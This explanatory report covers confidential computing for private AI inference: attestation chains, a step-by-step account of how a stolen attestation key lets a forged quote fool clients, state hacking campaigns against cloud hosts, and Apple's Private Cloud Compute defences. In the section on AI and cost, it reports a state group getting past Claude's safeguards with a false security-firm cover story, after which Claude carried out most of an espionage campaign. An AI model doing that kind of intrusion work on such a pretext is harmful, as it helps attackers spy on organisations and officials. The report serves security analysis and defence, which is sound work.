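# State attackers and private AI inference in the cloud: what confidential computing protects and what remains within reach

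## How private AI inference and its attestation chain work

Private AI inference means running an AI model on cloud servers so that the company operating those servers cannot read what users send to the model or what it returns. ("Inference" means using a trained model, as opposed to training one.) It relies on confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data during processing. Businesses want it for material they hesitate to show an outside provider, such as patient files or legal documents. The same hardware should also keep out an intruder who has taken over the provider's machines. State attackers, which are hacking groups that a government runs or backs, have the best chance of taking over those machines. They have money, staff, time and sometimes legal powers. Specialists disagree about how much such a group could still get.

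### What an ordinary server exposes

When someone sends a prompt to an ordinary AI service, encryption protects it only while it travels across the internet. The server then decrypts the text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds them in memory while its GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic, run the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the data that is unencrypted in memory and on the links between chips during this process: the prompt, the answer as it is generated, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the model uses for each new token.

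Anyone with enough privilege on the host can read all of it. The host is the physical machine and its control software, above all the hypervisor, which divides one machine among several virtual ones. The provider's administrators have that privilege as part of their normal work, and an intruder who steals an administrator's credentials gets the same access.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine and from its operator. In cloud AI, the TEE usually runs a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold, and it detects tampering, such as replacing new memory contents with old ones.

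For a long time, TEEs worked only on CPUs, which made them of little use for large models. NVIDIA brought them to GPUs in 2023, and its Hopper generation was the first GPU family to support them, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). A GPU in confidential mode starts only with verified firmware, blocks the host from accessing its protected memory and encrypts its traffic with the CPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that the H100, a Hopper chip, needs a CPU with its own TEE, and that without confidential mode a hostile hypervisor can leak any data that passes between the two.

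The operator still has considerable power, because the hypervisor creates the confidential virtual machine, allots its memory and can switch it off. *PAL*M* (2026), which presents a method for proving properties of AI models, uses the common attacker model for Intel's hardware, in which the attacker controls the host and can read or alter anything outside the protected boundary, such as disks and other virtual machines. It assumes that the CPU, the GPU hardware and Intel's TDX module (the software layer that manages confidential virtual machines) are sound, and it excludes denial of service. In the terms that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses for trusted computers in general, a TEE aims to provide confidentiality and integrity but not availability. Whoever controls the power can stop the service, so a state that only wants to take it offline does not need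 to attack the TEE.

The trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure would break the protection. For private inference, it contains the CPU and its microcode, the TDX module or AMD's equivalent, the GPU and its firmware, and every program inside the confidential virtual machine. Those programs are a large body of code that includes a complete operating-system kernel, the GPU driver and the software that serves the model. The trusted computing base excludes the host's own software and the people who administer the host.

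### One prompt from client to GPU and back

Because the hypervisor creates the confidential virtual machine, a hostile hypervisor could load a doctored version that copies every prompt to a third party. The hardware would protect this version just as it would the original. To detect the change, the client checks an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software the TEE has loaded, before it sends any data.

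Suppose a law firm's software is about to submit a contract for summary. It first asks the server for an attestation, which Intel calls a quote. In Phala's *Private Inference*, a vendor's description of its own service, the client sends a nonce (a single-use random number) with the request and verifies the quote on its own machine, so it does not have to rely on Phala's word. The signed quote must match that nonce, so an attacker cannot reuse a valid quote recorded from an earlier request.

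The client then checks the signature to confirm that the chip maker has certified the key that made it. Next it checks the measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software in the TEE. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing groups of confidential virtual machines, says the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the user programs, and that the CPU's secure processor computes it before the guest operating system starts. Changing one byte in any of these changes the measurement. To detect a change, the client needs a list of the measurements it will accept. Phala's client compares the measurement with such a list if the caller supplies one. A law firm that didn't supply a list would learn only that some program was running in a genuine TEE, so a doctored version would pass the check.

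The client next checks the machine's patch level. An Intel quote carries version numbers for the microcode and the TDX module, and Intel publishes signed lists of which versions are current and which have known vulnerabilities. A data centre can keep its own copies of those lists, since Intel's signature exposes any alteration and an expiry date limits how long an old copy is accepted. The client decides how strict to be. If it refuses every outdated machine, it may lose service for a while after each security fix, because large fleets take time to update.

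The last check is whether the encryption key belongs to the software in the TEE. At start-up that software generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in protected memory and puts a hash of the public one into a field of the quote that Intel reserves for user data. Intel's signature then covers the key as well as the measurement. When the law firm encrypts its contract to that key, only the software it has just checked should be able to decrypt it. In Phala's service the encrypted connection ends inside the confidential virtual machine. Many ordinary cloud services end it earlier, at a load balancer, the machine that spreads incoming requests over many servers, so the requests are unencrypted there.

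Verification is more complicated when a service has a gateway, which receives requests and passes them on to whichever model server is free. Phala runs the gateway itself in a TEE. The client verifies the gateway, and the gateway verifies the model servers behind it, so the law firm is relying on the gateway's software to check those servers correctly.

The host's network equipment then relays the contract as ciphertext to the confidential virtual machine, where the software decrypts it and turns it into tokens. To send these to the GPU, the driver encrypts them again with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also reveals tampering, and places the result in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that both the CPU and the GPU can reach. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it inside its own boundary. On the Blackwell machines that Asad and Grunseid tested, commands from the CPU to the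 GPU are also encrypted, as is traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs that share a large model. The answer returns by the same route, and the virtual machine encrypts it for the client.

Sources differ on whether data in the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid describe it as encrypted, and so does *C8s*. NVIDIA describes the memory in its Hopper design, which sits in the same package as the processor, as unencrypted but protected by a hardware firewall. The two arrangements offer about the same protection against an intruder who has taken over the host, but they may differ against someone who has the chip in a laboratory.

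### How the keys depend on one another

A client's verification software comes with the public half of one key, the chip maker's root key, because it cannot include the signing key of every server in advance. The attestation chain is the sequence of keys and certificates that leads from that root key to a particular attestation.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025), a proposal for tying confidential virtual machines to known data centres, describes Intel's chain. Intel's provisioning service issues a certificate for the provisioning certification key, which belongs to one physical platform. On that platform, two small programs signed by Intel run in enclaves, which are TEEs based on SGX, an older Intel design. One program uses the platform's key to certify an attestation key, and the other holds the attestation key and signs quotes with it. TDX attestation therefore depends on SGX. If someone can read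 secrets out of SGX enclaves on a machine, quotes from that machine can no longer be trusted, even if TDX itself has no flaw.

Attestation works only if the verifier trusts the root key that the hardware's signature chains to. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system for confidential AI on CPUs and GPUs, used a pre-production Intel machine. Such machines chain to a different Intel root key, so Intel's standard verification library could not verify the machine's quotes, even though the hardware worked. The researchers had to skip that check.

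NVIDIA has its own attestation chain, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, traces through five certificates. NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each GPU at manufacture. That key signs a certificate for the GPU's attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report, which contains measurements and identifies the GPU's firmware and driver. Three more certificates sit above the device's identity certificate, for the provisioner, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. A verifier checks the signatures and looks for revoked certificates before it requests the report.

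The GPU's report establishes that a genuine NVIDIA GPU somewhere is running in confidential mode. On its own it leaves open whether that GPU is the one attached to the virtual machine that the client is talking to. Designers therefore make the CPU the anchor. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the software in the confidential virtual machine first collects the GPU's report and then embeds it in the user-data field of the Intel quote, so that one Intel signature binds both. (The field is only 64 bytes long, room for a hash of a report; the report itself has to travel alongside.)

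The verifier in that system is a key broker, a service that releases secrets only to machines that pass its checks. It sends the quote to Intel Trust Authority, an online verification service, and checks the signature on the reply. It also compares the measurements with those of the expected boot software and validates NVIDIA's report itself. A model's owner can use a broker like this to protect the weights, which stay encrypted on disk until a machine passes the checks and receives the key.

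GPU attestation depends on CPU attestation, and mostly not the reverse. If a GPU's attestation key leaks, a sound confidential virtual machine may be tricked into trusting a bad GPU. If a CPU's key leaks, the software that was supposed to inspect the GPU may not exist, and the attacker can pair a false CPU quote with a genuine report from any confidential GPU they can access.

A thief with one stolen CPU attestation key can pass all of the law firm's checks. The thief forges a quote on an ordinary computer with no TEE. The quote contains the measurement that honest providers publish and clients expect, current version numbers (assuming the machine that lost the key was up to date), the client's own nonce, and a hash of a public key that the thief made. The thief signs it with the stolen key. Each check passes because it compares the quote with something the thief could copy or choose. The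 law firm then encrypts its contract with the thief's public key, so the thief can read it. The false server can pass the contract on to the real service and return a real answer, so nobody at the firm will notice anything odd.

The same forged quote would work on a key broker that accepts the platform, so a single stolen key can put the model's weights at risk too. The stolen key does not let an attacker read the memory of a genuine TEE or decrypt traffic that a client has already exchanged with one. Stealing a key higher in the chain does more damage. With the platform's certification key, an attacker can approve new attestation keys for that machine, and with a chip maker's root key, they could certify machines that never existed. Chip makers can revoke a certificate once they learn of a theft, but a thief who uses the key carefully gives them no reason to investigate. Researchers with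 physical access to servers extracted working keys in 2025.

### Who runs such services, and at what cost

Apple, Google and Meta already had private AI clouds in production when the essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* appeared on the forum LessWrong. Its author guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic were building their own, and stressed that users must still trust the chip maker, outside network operators and abuse-monitoring systems.

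On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of a feature called Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted during processing in "attested confidential environments". It also reports that the feature is in alpha, with a preview for developers, and that OpenAI is adding confidential computing capacity but has given no date for general release. OpenAI has not set a price either, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026).

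OpenAI had been preparing for Private Inference for some months. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published in August, previewed Private Safety Processing, a companion system that looks for misuse across several interactions while keeping the company's promise to delete prompts after processing them. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI named confidential computing and remote attestation among the tools that could serve both safety and privacy. The promise to delete prompts depends on the conduct of a company that could read them, while Private Inference should prevent the company from reading them at all.

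凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic took another route in September 2026. Its scheme for businesses keeps stored data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys. This protects records after the model has processed them, which is different from hiding a prompt during processing.

Confidential mode reduced inference throughput by only about 1 to 3% on a well-configured system in tests by Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, which makes speed a weaker reason to leave it off than it used to be. They ran the same models with the protection on and off on an Intel server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Their paper assumes the protection is secure and measures its effect on speed, so it is not evidence that the protection holds.

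The larger slowdowns seen in practice, 30 to 40%, came mostly from software that had not adapted to encrypted links, although short answers to long prompts could also cause slowdowns that large. The GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed in confidential mode; delays arise where data or commands cross an encrypted boundary. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a model may need well over a hundred commands to produce each token. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as slow. When Asad and Grunseid bundled all the commands into one package the GPU could replay by itself, the slowdown fell to 4%. Traffic between GPUs is harder to reduce, so training on eight GPUs still lost 10 to 13% in performance.

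Attestation also adds a delay. *EnclaveX* reports a mean of 1.16 seconds to attest a TDX virtual machine with one H200 GPU. That measurement used locally cached Intel certificates and omitted the final check, which the pre-production chip made impossible. A client that keeps its connection open waits only once per session, so a user would hardly notice.

### What there is to steal, and where a thief can stand

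Prompts and answers are the most obvious targets. A government will often want those of particular people, such as a ministry's staff or a company's negotiators, and may have little use for the rest. A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once to run it indefinitely. Stolen keys are useful in later attacks. They include the attestation keys that make a server look trustworthy, the private keys inside each TEE, and the keys that decrypt stored weights.

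How much of this an attacker can reach depends on where they start. The table assumes that the TEE works as its makers intend, except where the attacker is already inside it or has compromised a supplier.

| Position | What the attacker controls | What comes within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Lines between user and service | Ciphertext, plus who connects, when, and how much they send |
| Gateway | The machine that routes requests | Prompts and answers if it decrypts them outside a TEE; otherwise the choice of server for each request |
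| Host | The hypervisor and host operating system | Encrypted memory, timing and access patterns, and the power to stop the machine |
| Inside the TEE | A flawed program in the confidential virtual machine | Prompts, answers and possibly weights, in plain form |
| Beside the hardware | The circuit board, memory modules and cables | Electrical signals between chips, to record or alter |
| Supplier | A maker of chips, firmware or software | Signing keys, or a hidden flaw in every machine that the supplier equips |

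The patterns in the host's row are side channels, which leak information through timing, size or access patterns rather than the data itself. To reduce this risk, NVIDIA restricts fine-grained timers and turns off detailed profiling when a GPU runs in confidential mode, as Asad and Grunseid found when those tools stopped working for them.

An attacker inside the TEE can see more than an attacker anywhere else, and the attestation may show no sign of the intrusion. The launch measurement records the software as it was at launch. If someone later exploits a bug in the inference server, the program on disk is still the approved one, and the launch measurement still matches.

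Attackers can also combine positions, which matters more for a well-funded group than any single position. A stolen attestation key doesn't give an attacker any prompts by itself, because clients must first connect to the false server. Someone who spends a few days with physical access to one machine to get the key still needs a foothold in the network or at a gateway to direct the right customers to that server. A small criminal gang would struggle to arrange both, but an intelligence service can assign them to different teams.

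## What state hacking groups have done to cloud systems

Hacking groups tied to the Chinese state have already reached several of those positions in ordinary cloud and telephone systems. They took email, passwords and communications data, not private AI prompts. The cases are good evidence of what such groups can reach and how long they stay, but they don't establish whether a TEE would have withstood the attacks.

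### A forged pass to any mailbox

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on serious cyber incidents, attributes the theft to a group affiliated with China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Storm-0558 could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

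Storm-0558 didn't need passwords because it could forge login tokens. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail servers admit anyone whose token has a valid signature. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. That key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft had begun to list its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. Business mail servers therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, and the group could open almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

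This is the closest precedent for a forged attestation. Like the law firm's software in the earlier example, the mail servers could check only the signature, and the signature was genuine. A flaw like theirs could also occur in private inference, because software that verifies quotes has to check that a key is allowed to sign for that kind of machine, and its programmers can get that wrong.

The Microsoft key opened mailboxes containing old correspondence, whereas an attacker with a stolen attestation key has to draw clients to a false server and gets only what they send from then on. An attestation key also belongs to a single machine, but a client that accepts any genuine server will accept a quote forged with the stolen key of any one of them.

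Nobody outside the group knows how it got the key. Microsoft listed 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography and an insider who stole the key as it was being created. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer writes when it fails. It corrected this in March 2024 because it had found no dump containing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board also left open whether the group had taken other keys.

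The best lead is an intrusion in 2021. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks and given an Affirmed engineer a corporate login. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's computer before the purchase. The group captured an authentication token from that machine and replayed it to enter Microsoft's network, where it looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are connected but gave the Board no specific evidence.

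The key should also have been out of use by then, since Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced consumer keys by hand and infrequently, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the manual process contributed to a large outage. It also had no alert for old keys that were still active. Chip makers may well manage their root keys better, but clients cannot check how they do it, and these failures happened at one of the largest security vendors in the world.

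The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft. Its security team spotted anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the next day it saw several alerts from a rule that its own staff had written for a log of mailbox access. Customers could get that log only with a more expensive licence. Once Microsoft invalidated the key, the group lost its access and turned almost immediately to phishing. Revocation worked, but it depended on someone first detecting the theft. A forged attestation would leave fewer traces, because the thief would control the false server and its logs. At most, the real provider might see a customer's requests coming from an unfamiliar address, if the thief relayed them.

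Storm-0558 has been active since about 2000 and has long stolen the means of authentication. Google linked at least one entity tied to it to the group behind Operation Aurora, the 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft from RSA. The thieves took the secret keys behind RSA's SecurID tokens, which tens of millions of people used to produce login codes. This was an attack from the supplier's position, because robbing one manufacturer let the group threaten every customer that relied on its product. Investigators of the Aurora attacks found that the intruders wanted to know where companies kept their login keys and which engineers had written the login code. A group with those interests would have an obvious reason to study how Intel, AMD and NVIDIA certify their chips.

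### More than a year on the management servers

Confidential computing is designed to protect against an attacker who controls the host, and state groups have spent a lot of time on hosts. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing remote access. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes BRICKSTORM intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had investigated since March 2025. The victims included law firms, software providers and technology companies. Mandiant attributes the campaign to a group it calls UNC5221 and to related groups with suspected links to China.

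The intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Many victims had deleted their logs from the time of the break-in before anyone investigated, so Mandiant often couldn't tell how the group got in. In at least one case it used a zero-day, a flaw that the product's maker doesn't yet know about. The group preferred to install BRICKSTORM on network appliances and other equipment that can't run ordinary security-monitoring software. At one victim, it installed a new copy after the investigation had started, with a timer that kept the program inactive until a date months later.

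The group then moved from the appliances to VMware vCenter, a server that creates, copies and deletes an organisation's virtual machines. In at least two cases, it copied machines that held credentials, such as login servers and password vaults. In one logged case, the copying took under five minutes, and the group deleted the copy about 24 minutes later. It took the files it wanted from the copied disk without ever switching the copy on, so the security software inside never ran. Yoder and colleagues also found that the group downloaded source code and read the email of chosen people, including developers and system administrators.

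*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint report by the US agencies CISA and NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, shows how quickly intruders moved through one organisation's systems. They entered its web server on 11 April 2024 and copied the database of user accounts from another server the same day. The next day they reached a second server holding user accounts, on the internal network, where they obtained an outside IT contractor's credentials and used them to get into vCenter. They also exported cryptographic keys from the organisation's federation server, which confirms staff identities to other services at login. If the keys included the one used to sign those confirmations, the intruders could have forged logins much as Storm-0558 did. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, almost 17 months after they first got in.

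Copying the machines would have yielded much less if they had been confidential virtual machines. The disk copies would have been unreadable, provided that a key broker released the disk keys only after attestation, and the host could not have read the memory. But a provider of private inference also runs login servers, password vaults and build systems, and these may be ordinary virtual machines. If the key broker is also an ordinary virtual machine, an intruder who copies it could get the keys that decrypt the model's weights without attacking a TEE. Source code and administrators' email can also help a group find bugs in the software that handles prompts, or impersonate the staff who decide which measurements clients should accept.

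A second group, UNC3886, has gone further into the hypervisor itself. Mandiant suspects that it also works for China. *Cloaked and Covert* (Boonyakarn, Chew and colleagues, 2024) traces the group's use of a vCenter zero-day back to late 2021. Investigators first found malware in VMware's hypervisors in September 2022 and were still studying new operations by the group in 2023. During these intrusions, UNC3886 exploited three more zero-days in VMware's products and Fortinet's firewalls. After taking over vCenter and then the hypervisors, it had total control of the virtual machines running on them.

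The hackers kept separate footholds in network devices, hypervisors and virtual machines, so that if a defender cleaned one layer, the group would still have access through the others. They replaced the programs administrators use for remote login with versions that recorded passwords, and then blocked updates that would have overwritten those versions. Credentials are the only thing investigators could confidently say the group stole, because it had erased most of its traces.

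One of the VMware flaws was in VMware Tools, a helper program that runs inside a virtual machine and takes instructions from the host. The flaw let UNC3886 give those instructions without logging in to the virtual machine. SecurityWeek reported that it was rated "low severity" because an attacker must fully control the host before using it. That reasoning is fair for ordinary virtualisation, where whoever controls the host can read the virtual machines anyway. Confidential computing is meant to protect virtual machines from the host, so any flaw that lets the host give orders to the software inside becomes serious. If a provider left a similar helper in its confidential virtual machine, the host would have a way in that memory encryption doesn't block.

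UNC3886 also took a victim's TLS certificate and private key from a compromised firewall and reused them to disguise its own traffic. TLS is the encryption that protects ordinary web connections. The same theft at an AI provider's gateway would let an intruder impersonate the service to any client that checks only the web certificate. A client that also checks an attestation would refuse the connection, unless the intruder also had a stolen attestation key.

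The length of these stays matters for private inference even if the TEE is secure when the intruder arrives, because researchers do find flaws in TEEs. A group that already controls the host when a flaw becomes public can use it at once on every machine the provider hasn't yet fixed. Over 393 days, waiting for such a flaw may be enough.

### Routers in the core of the network

Another set of Chinese operations, most often called Salt Typhoon, shows how a state can gain access to the networks between users and services. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI that agencies from a dozen other countries also signed, dates the activity to at least 2021. The intruders concentrated on the large routers that carry traffic for telecommunications companies, but also broke into government, transport, hotel and military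 networks. They entered the networks of AT&T and Verizon, among others, according to TelecomTV's *Security agencies team up for Salt Typhoon warning*, and a senior US official, Anne Neuberger, described their access as "broad and full". ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations* reports that the campaign reached more than 80 countries.

The intruders exploited published flaws in routers and firewalls that owners could have patched, including one catalogued in 2018. The agencies had not seen them use any zero-days. The intruders then changed the routers' settings to allow traffic from their own addresses, opened extra ports and built hidden tunnels out. The agencies describe the access as long-term, and still regard how the intruders first got in as a major gap in their knowledge.

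On some routers, the group rerouted traffic or turned on mirroring, which sends a copy of passing traffic elsewhere. According to the advisory, the stolen data lets Chinese intelligence identify its targets and follow their communications and movements around the world.

An intruder in that position could not read copied traffic to a private AI service, but would still have a record of the connections. An intelligence agency that already has telephone and hotel records could match those connections to a particular official or negotiating team.

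An attacker who has stolen an attestation key still needs to direct the right customers to a false server, and control of routing is more useful for that than a copy of the traffic. Controlling a router on the path between a ministry and its AI provider would be enough to redirect the ministry's traffic, though the attacker would probably also need a web certificate in the provider's name. Separate Chinese groups have now obtained a signing key, a TLS key and control of backbone routers. The sources describe these as separate operations against different victims. Combining them against one service would be harder than carrying out any one alone, but for an intelligence agency the difficulty is mostly coordination.

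### What AI does to the cost

Most of this work used to need skilled people for months at a time. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of a campaign that had used its own model, Claude. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the main facts in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labels GTG-1002, got Claude's help by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

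The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and it reflects the number of steps rather than their difficulty. Even so, a team that does only a tenth or a fifth of the work can attempt several times as many targets. The models have improved a great deal in the year since.

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of its hardest test of that kind, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the test's designers considered likely threats in advance, had the security design reviewed and planted no deliberate way in, so a model has to find its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised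 it. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

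The test was easier than a real intrusion because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

The missing security team matters most when comparing the result with BRICKSTORM. That campaign succeeded because the intruders went undetected for a year, and Zero Energy doesn't test whether a model can avoid detection. The importance of the head start is harder to judge, though an intruder with a contractor's stolen password has one too.

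Safeguards offer less protection against states. GTG-1002 got past Claude's with a cover story. A government can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, where no provider can refuse a request. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cyber tests. AISI later found that the gap had narrowed, but it would not predict whether open models would match the larger jumps of 2026. The remaining option is to steal the weights of a leading model, and preventing such theft is one aim of private inference. A government that had the weights could remove the safeguards, which would give it a tool much like the one AISI tested.

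Results on real products are more mixed than on the simulated network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a set of challenges called FrontierCyber, in which a model looks for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

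As intrusion gets easier, more groups will reach the host of a private inference service, and sooner. Confidential computing's threat model already includes an attacker on the host, but a state can also use the same models to search for flaws in the trusted computing base.

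## The case that private AI clouds can withstand state attackers

Apple planned for this kind of attacker when it designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that answer requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The threat model in its June 2024 design post, *Private Cloud Compute*, includes "exceptionally sophisticated attackers" who tamper with servers in the supply chain or try to get into the data centres. Apple accepts that such attackers might break some of the hardware's protections and read what a server is processing.

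The argument that a private AI cloud can withstand a state attacker allows for some servers being compromised, but depends on limiting what the attacker gains. An intelligence service that captures a few servers should get only scraps of text from random users, and one that captures enough servers to follow a particular person should get caught. Apple has five requirements meant to achieve this: stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability and verifiable transparency.

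### What a captured server holds

Storm-0558 could read old correspondence because Microsoft's mail servers stored it. A PCC server, which Apple calls a node, should instead use a request only to answer it and delete the data once it has replied. Apple calls this stateless computation. Deletion depends on software that may have bugs, so Apple added two safeguards. The node periodically recycles the areas of memory that handle user data. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips, also makes new random encryption keys for the node's data volume at every restart and never saves them, so any data left there becomes unreadable.

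There is a little outside evidence that Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) doesn't retain users' requests. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered Apple's software on Macs and iPhones so that they could send PCC their own questions. They found that its answers didn't depend on earlier requests. A node that secretly kept copies could behave the same way, so the result rules out only retention that affects later answers.

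Apple uses "enforceable guarantees" to mean that technical limits, not staff policy, should protect the data. It warns against a load balancer that decrypts traffic and ends up logging thousands of requests during troubleshooting. In PCC, the user's device encrypts each request to the keys of nodes it has already checked, and the load balancers never hold the keys needed to decrypt it. A node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and nobody can add to the approved list while the node is running. This blocks a common way of exploiting a bug, making the server run new code. Apple also used Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors, to write the software that controls and dispatches requests.

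The protection is probably weaker on the GPU. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a security company's review of the 2024 design post, notes that Apple's GPU code is probably written in Metal, which doesn't prevent those errors. The company had earlier found LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program on a GPU read another program's language-model output. Apple's M2 chips were still vulnerable to it at the time of the review.

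The BRICKSTORM intruders got far into their victims' networks with stolen administrator credentials. Such credentials should be of little use on a PCC node, because Apple left out remote shells and debugging tools. Even during an outage, an engineer can't log in to a node. The node also has no general-purpose logging, and only metrics that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave it, so Apple's engineers have less information when something goes wrong.

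### Hiding one user among the rest

Non-targetability means that an attacker cannot single out one user's data without attacking the whole service. To provide it, Apple has to hide the user's identity from every component that chooses where a request goes.

Suppose a trade negotiator asks her phone to summarise a long email. The phone has to show that it is entitled to use PCC without revealing whose phone it is. According to Dittmar and colleagues, the phone first identifies itself to an Apple service, which issues a token-granting token, one for each user and device. The phone presents that token to a separate service, which returns a batch of one-time tokens. It then attaches one of these to each request.

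Apple issues both kinds of token with blind signatures, which let a server sign a number without access to it. In simplified form, the phone generates a number *m* and a secret random number *r*, and sends the server *m* × *r*^*e*, where *e* is part of the server's public key. The server signs by raising this to its private exponent *d*. All the arithmetic is modulo a large number, and the keys are built so that *r*^(*ed*) equals *r*, so the result is *m*^*d* × *r*. The phone divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, a valid signature on *m*. When the server later receives *m* with its signature, it can verify the token but can't identify the phone that requested it.

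The phone's network address could still identify the negotiator, so the request passes through another company's relay, using Oblivious HTTP, a standard from the IETF, the internet's main standards body. The relay receives the phone's address but never the plaintext, and Apple's gateway never receives the address. To steer requests by address, an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and Apple's load balancer.

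The load balancer then sends the negotiator's phone a list of nodes that are likely to be free. It receives nothing that identifies her, so it cannot single her out and direct her to a captured node. Her phone checks the nodes' certificates and attestations, then encrypts the request so that only those nodes can decrypt it.

This makes a single stolen key much less useful than in the law firm's case. A thief who has captured a PCC node can't redirect a particular customer's traffic to it, so they have to wait for the negotiator's traffic to reach it by chance.

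### What ten captured nodes would catch

How long would that take? Suppose that PCC has 10,000 nodes. Apple doesn't publish the number, but an independent audit report from June 2026 mentions that one certification session may cover thousands. Suppose also that an attacker has secretly captured 10 of them and that each request goes to one node at random. Each request then has a 0.999 chance of missing all the captured nodes. If the negotiator sends 1,000 requests, the chance that at least one reaches a captured node is

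1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

She could send that many requests in a day, though most people would take weeks, because Apple cuts off a token-granting token only after roughly 1,000 requests, according to Dittmar and colleagues.

The 63% figure is better for Apple than it sounds, because it is the chance of catching at least one of the target's 1,000 requests. On average the attacker gets one, with a 37% chance of getting none and only a 26% chance of getting two or more. To read half of the target's requests, the attacker would need to control half the fleet. A caught request also doesn't identify its sender. If PCC handles a billion requests over the same period, the ten nodes catch about a million, and the attacker has to work out which of them, if any, came from the target.

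That last step may be easier than it sounds. Trail of Bits notes that Apple can strip personal details from a request's metadata but not from the prompt itself, and an email to the negotiator probably contains her name. Searching a million prompts for mentions of one ministry would once have been a big job, but language models now make it easy. An attacker who would accept any information from the ministry also has better odds. If 1,000 officials each send 1,000 requests, about 1,000 of those requests will reach the ten nodes. Non-targetability therefore gives strong protection against surveillance of one person, but much weaker protection against an attacker collecting whatever it can from a large institution.

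Dittmar and colleagues also found that a captured node can link requests. With each request, the node receives the user's token-granting token and a value that ties the one-time token to it. Two requests from the same phone carry the same token-granting token, so if one contains the negotiator's name, the attacker can attach her name to the other. Only the node that processes a request receives all of these values, so the attacker can't use them to find requests that went to other nodes. They help only in the 26% of cases where the captured nodes receive more than one of her requests.

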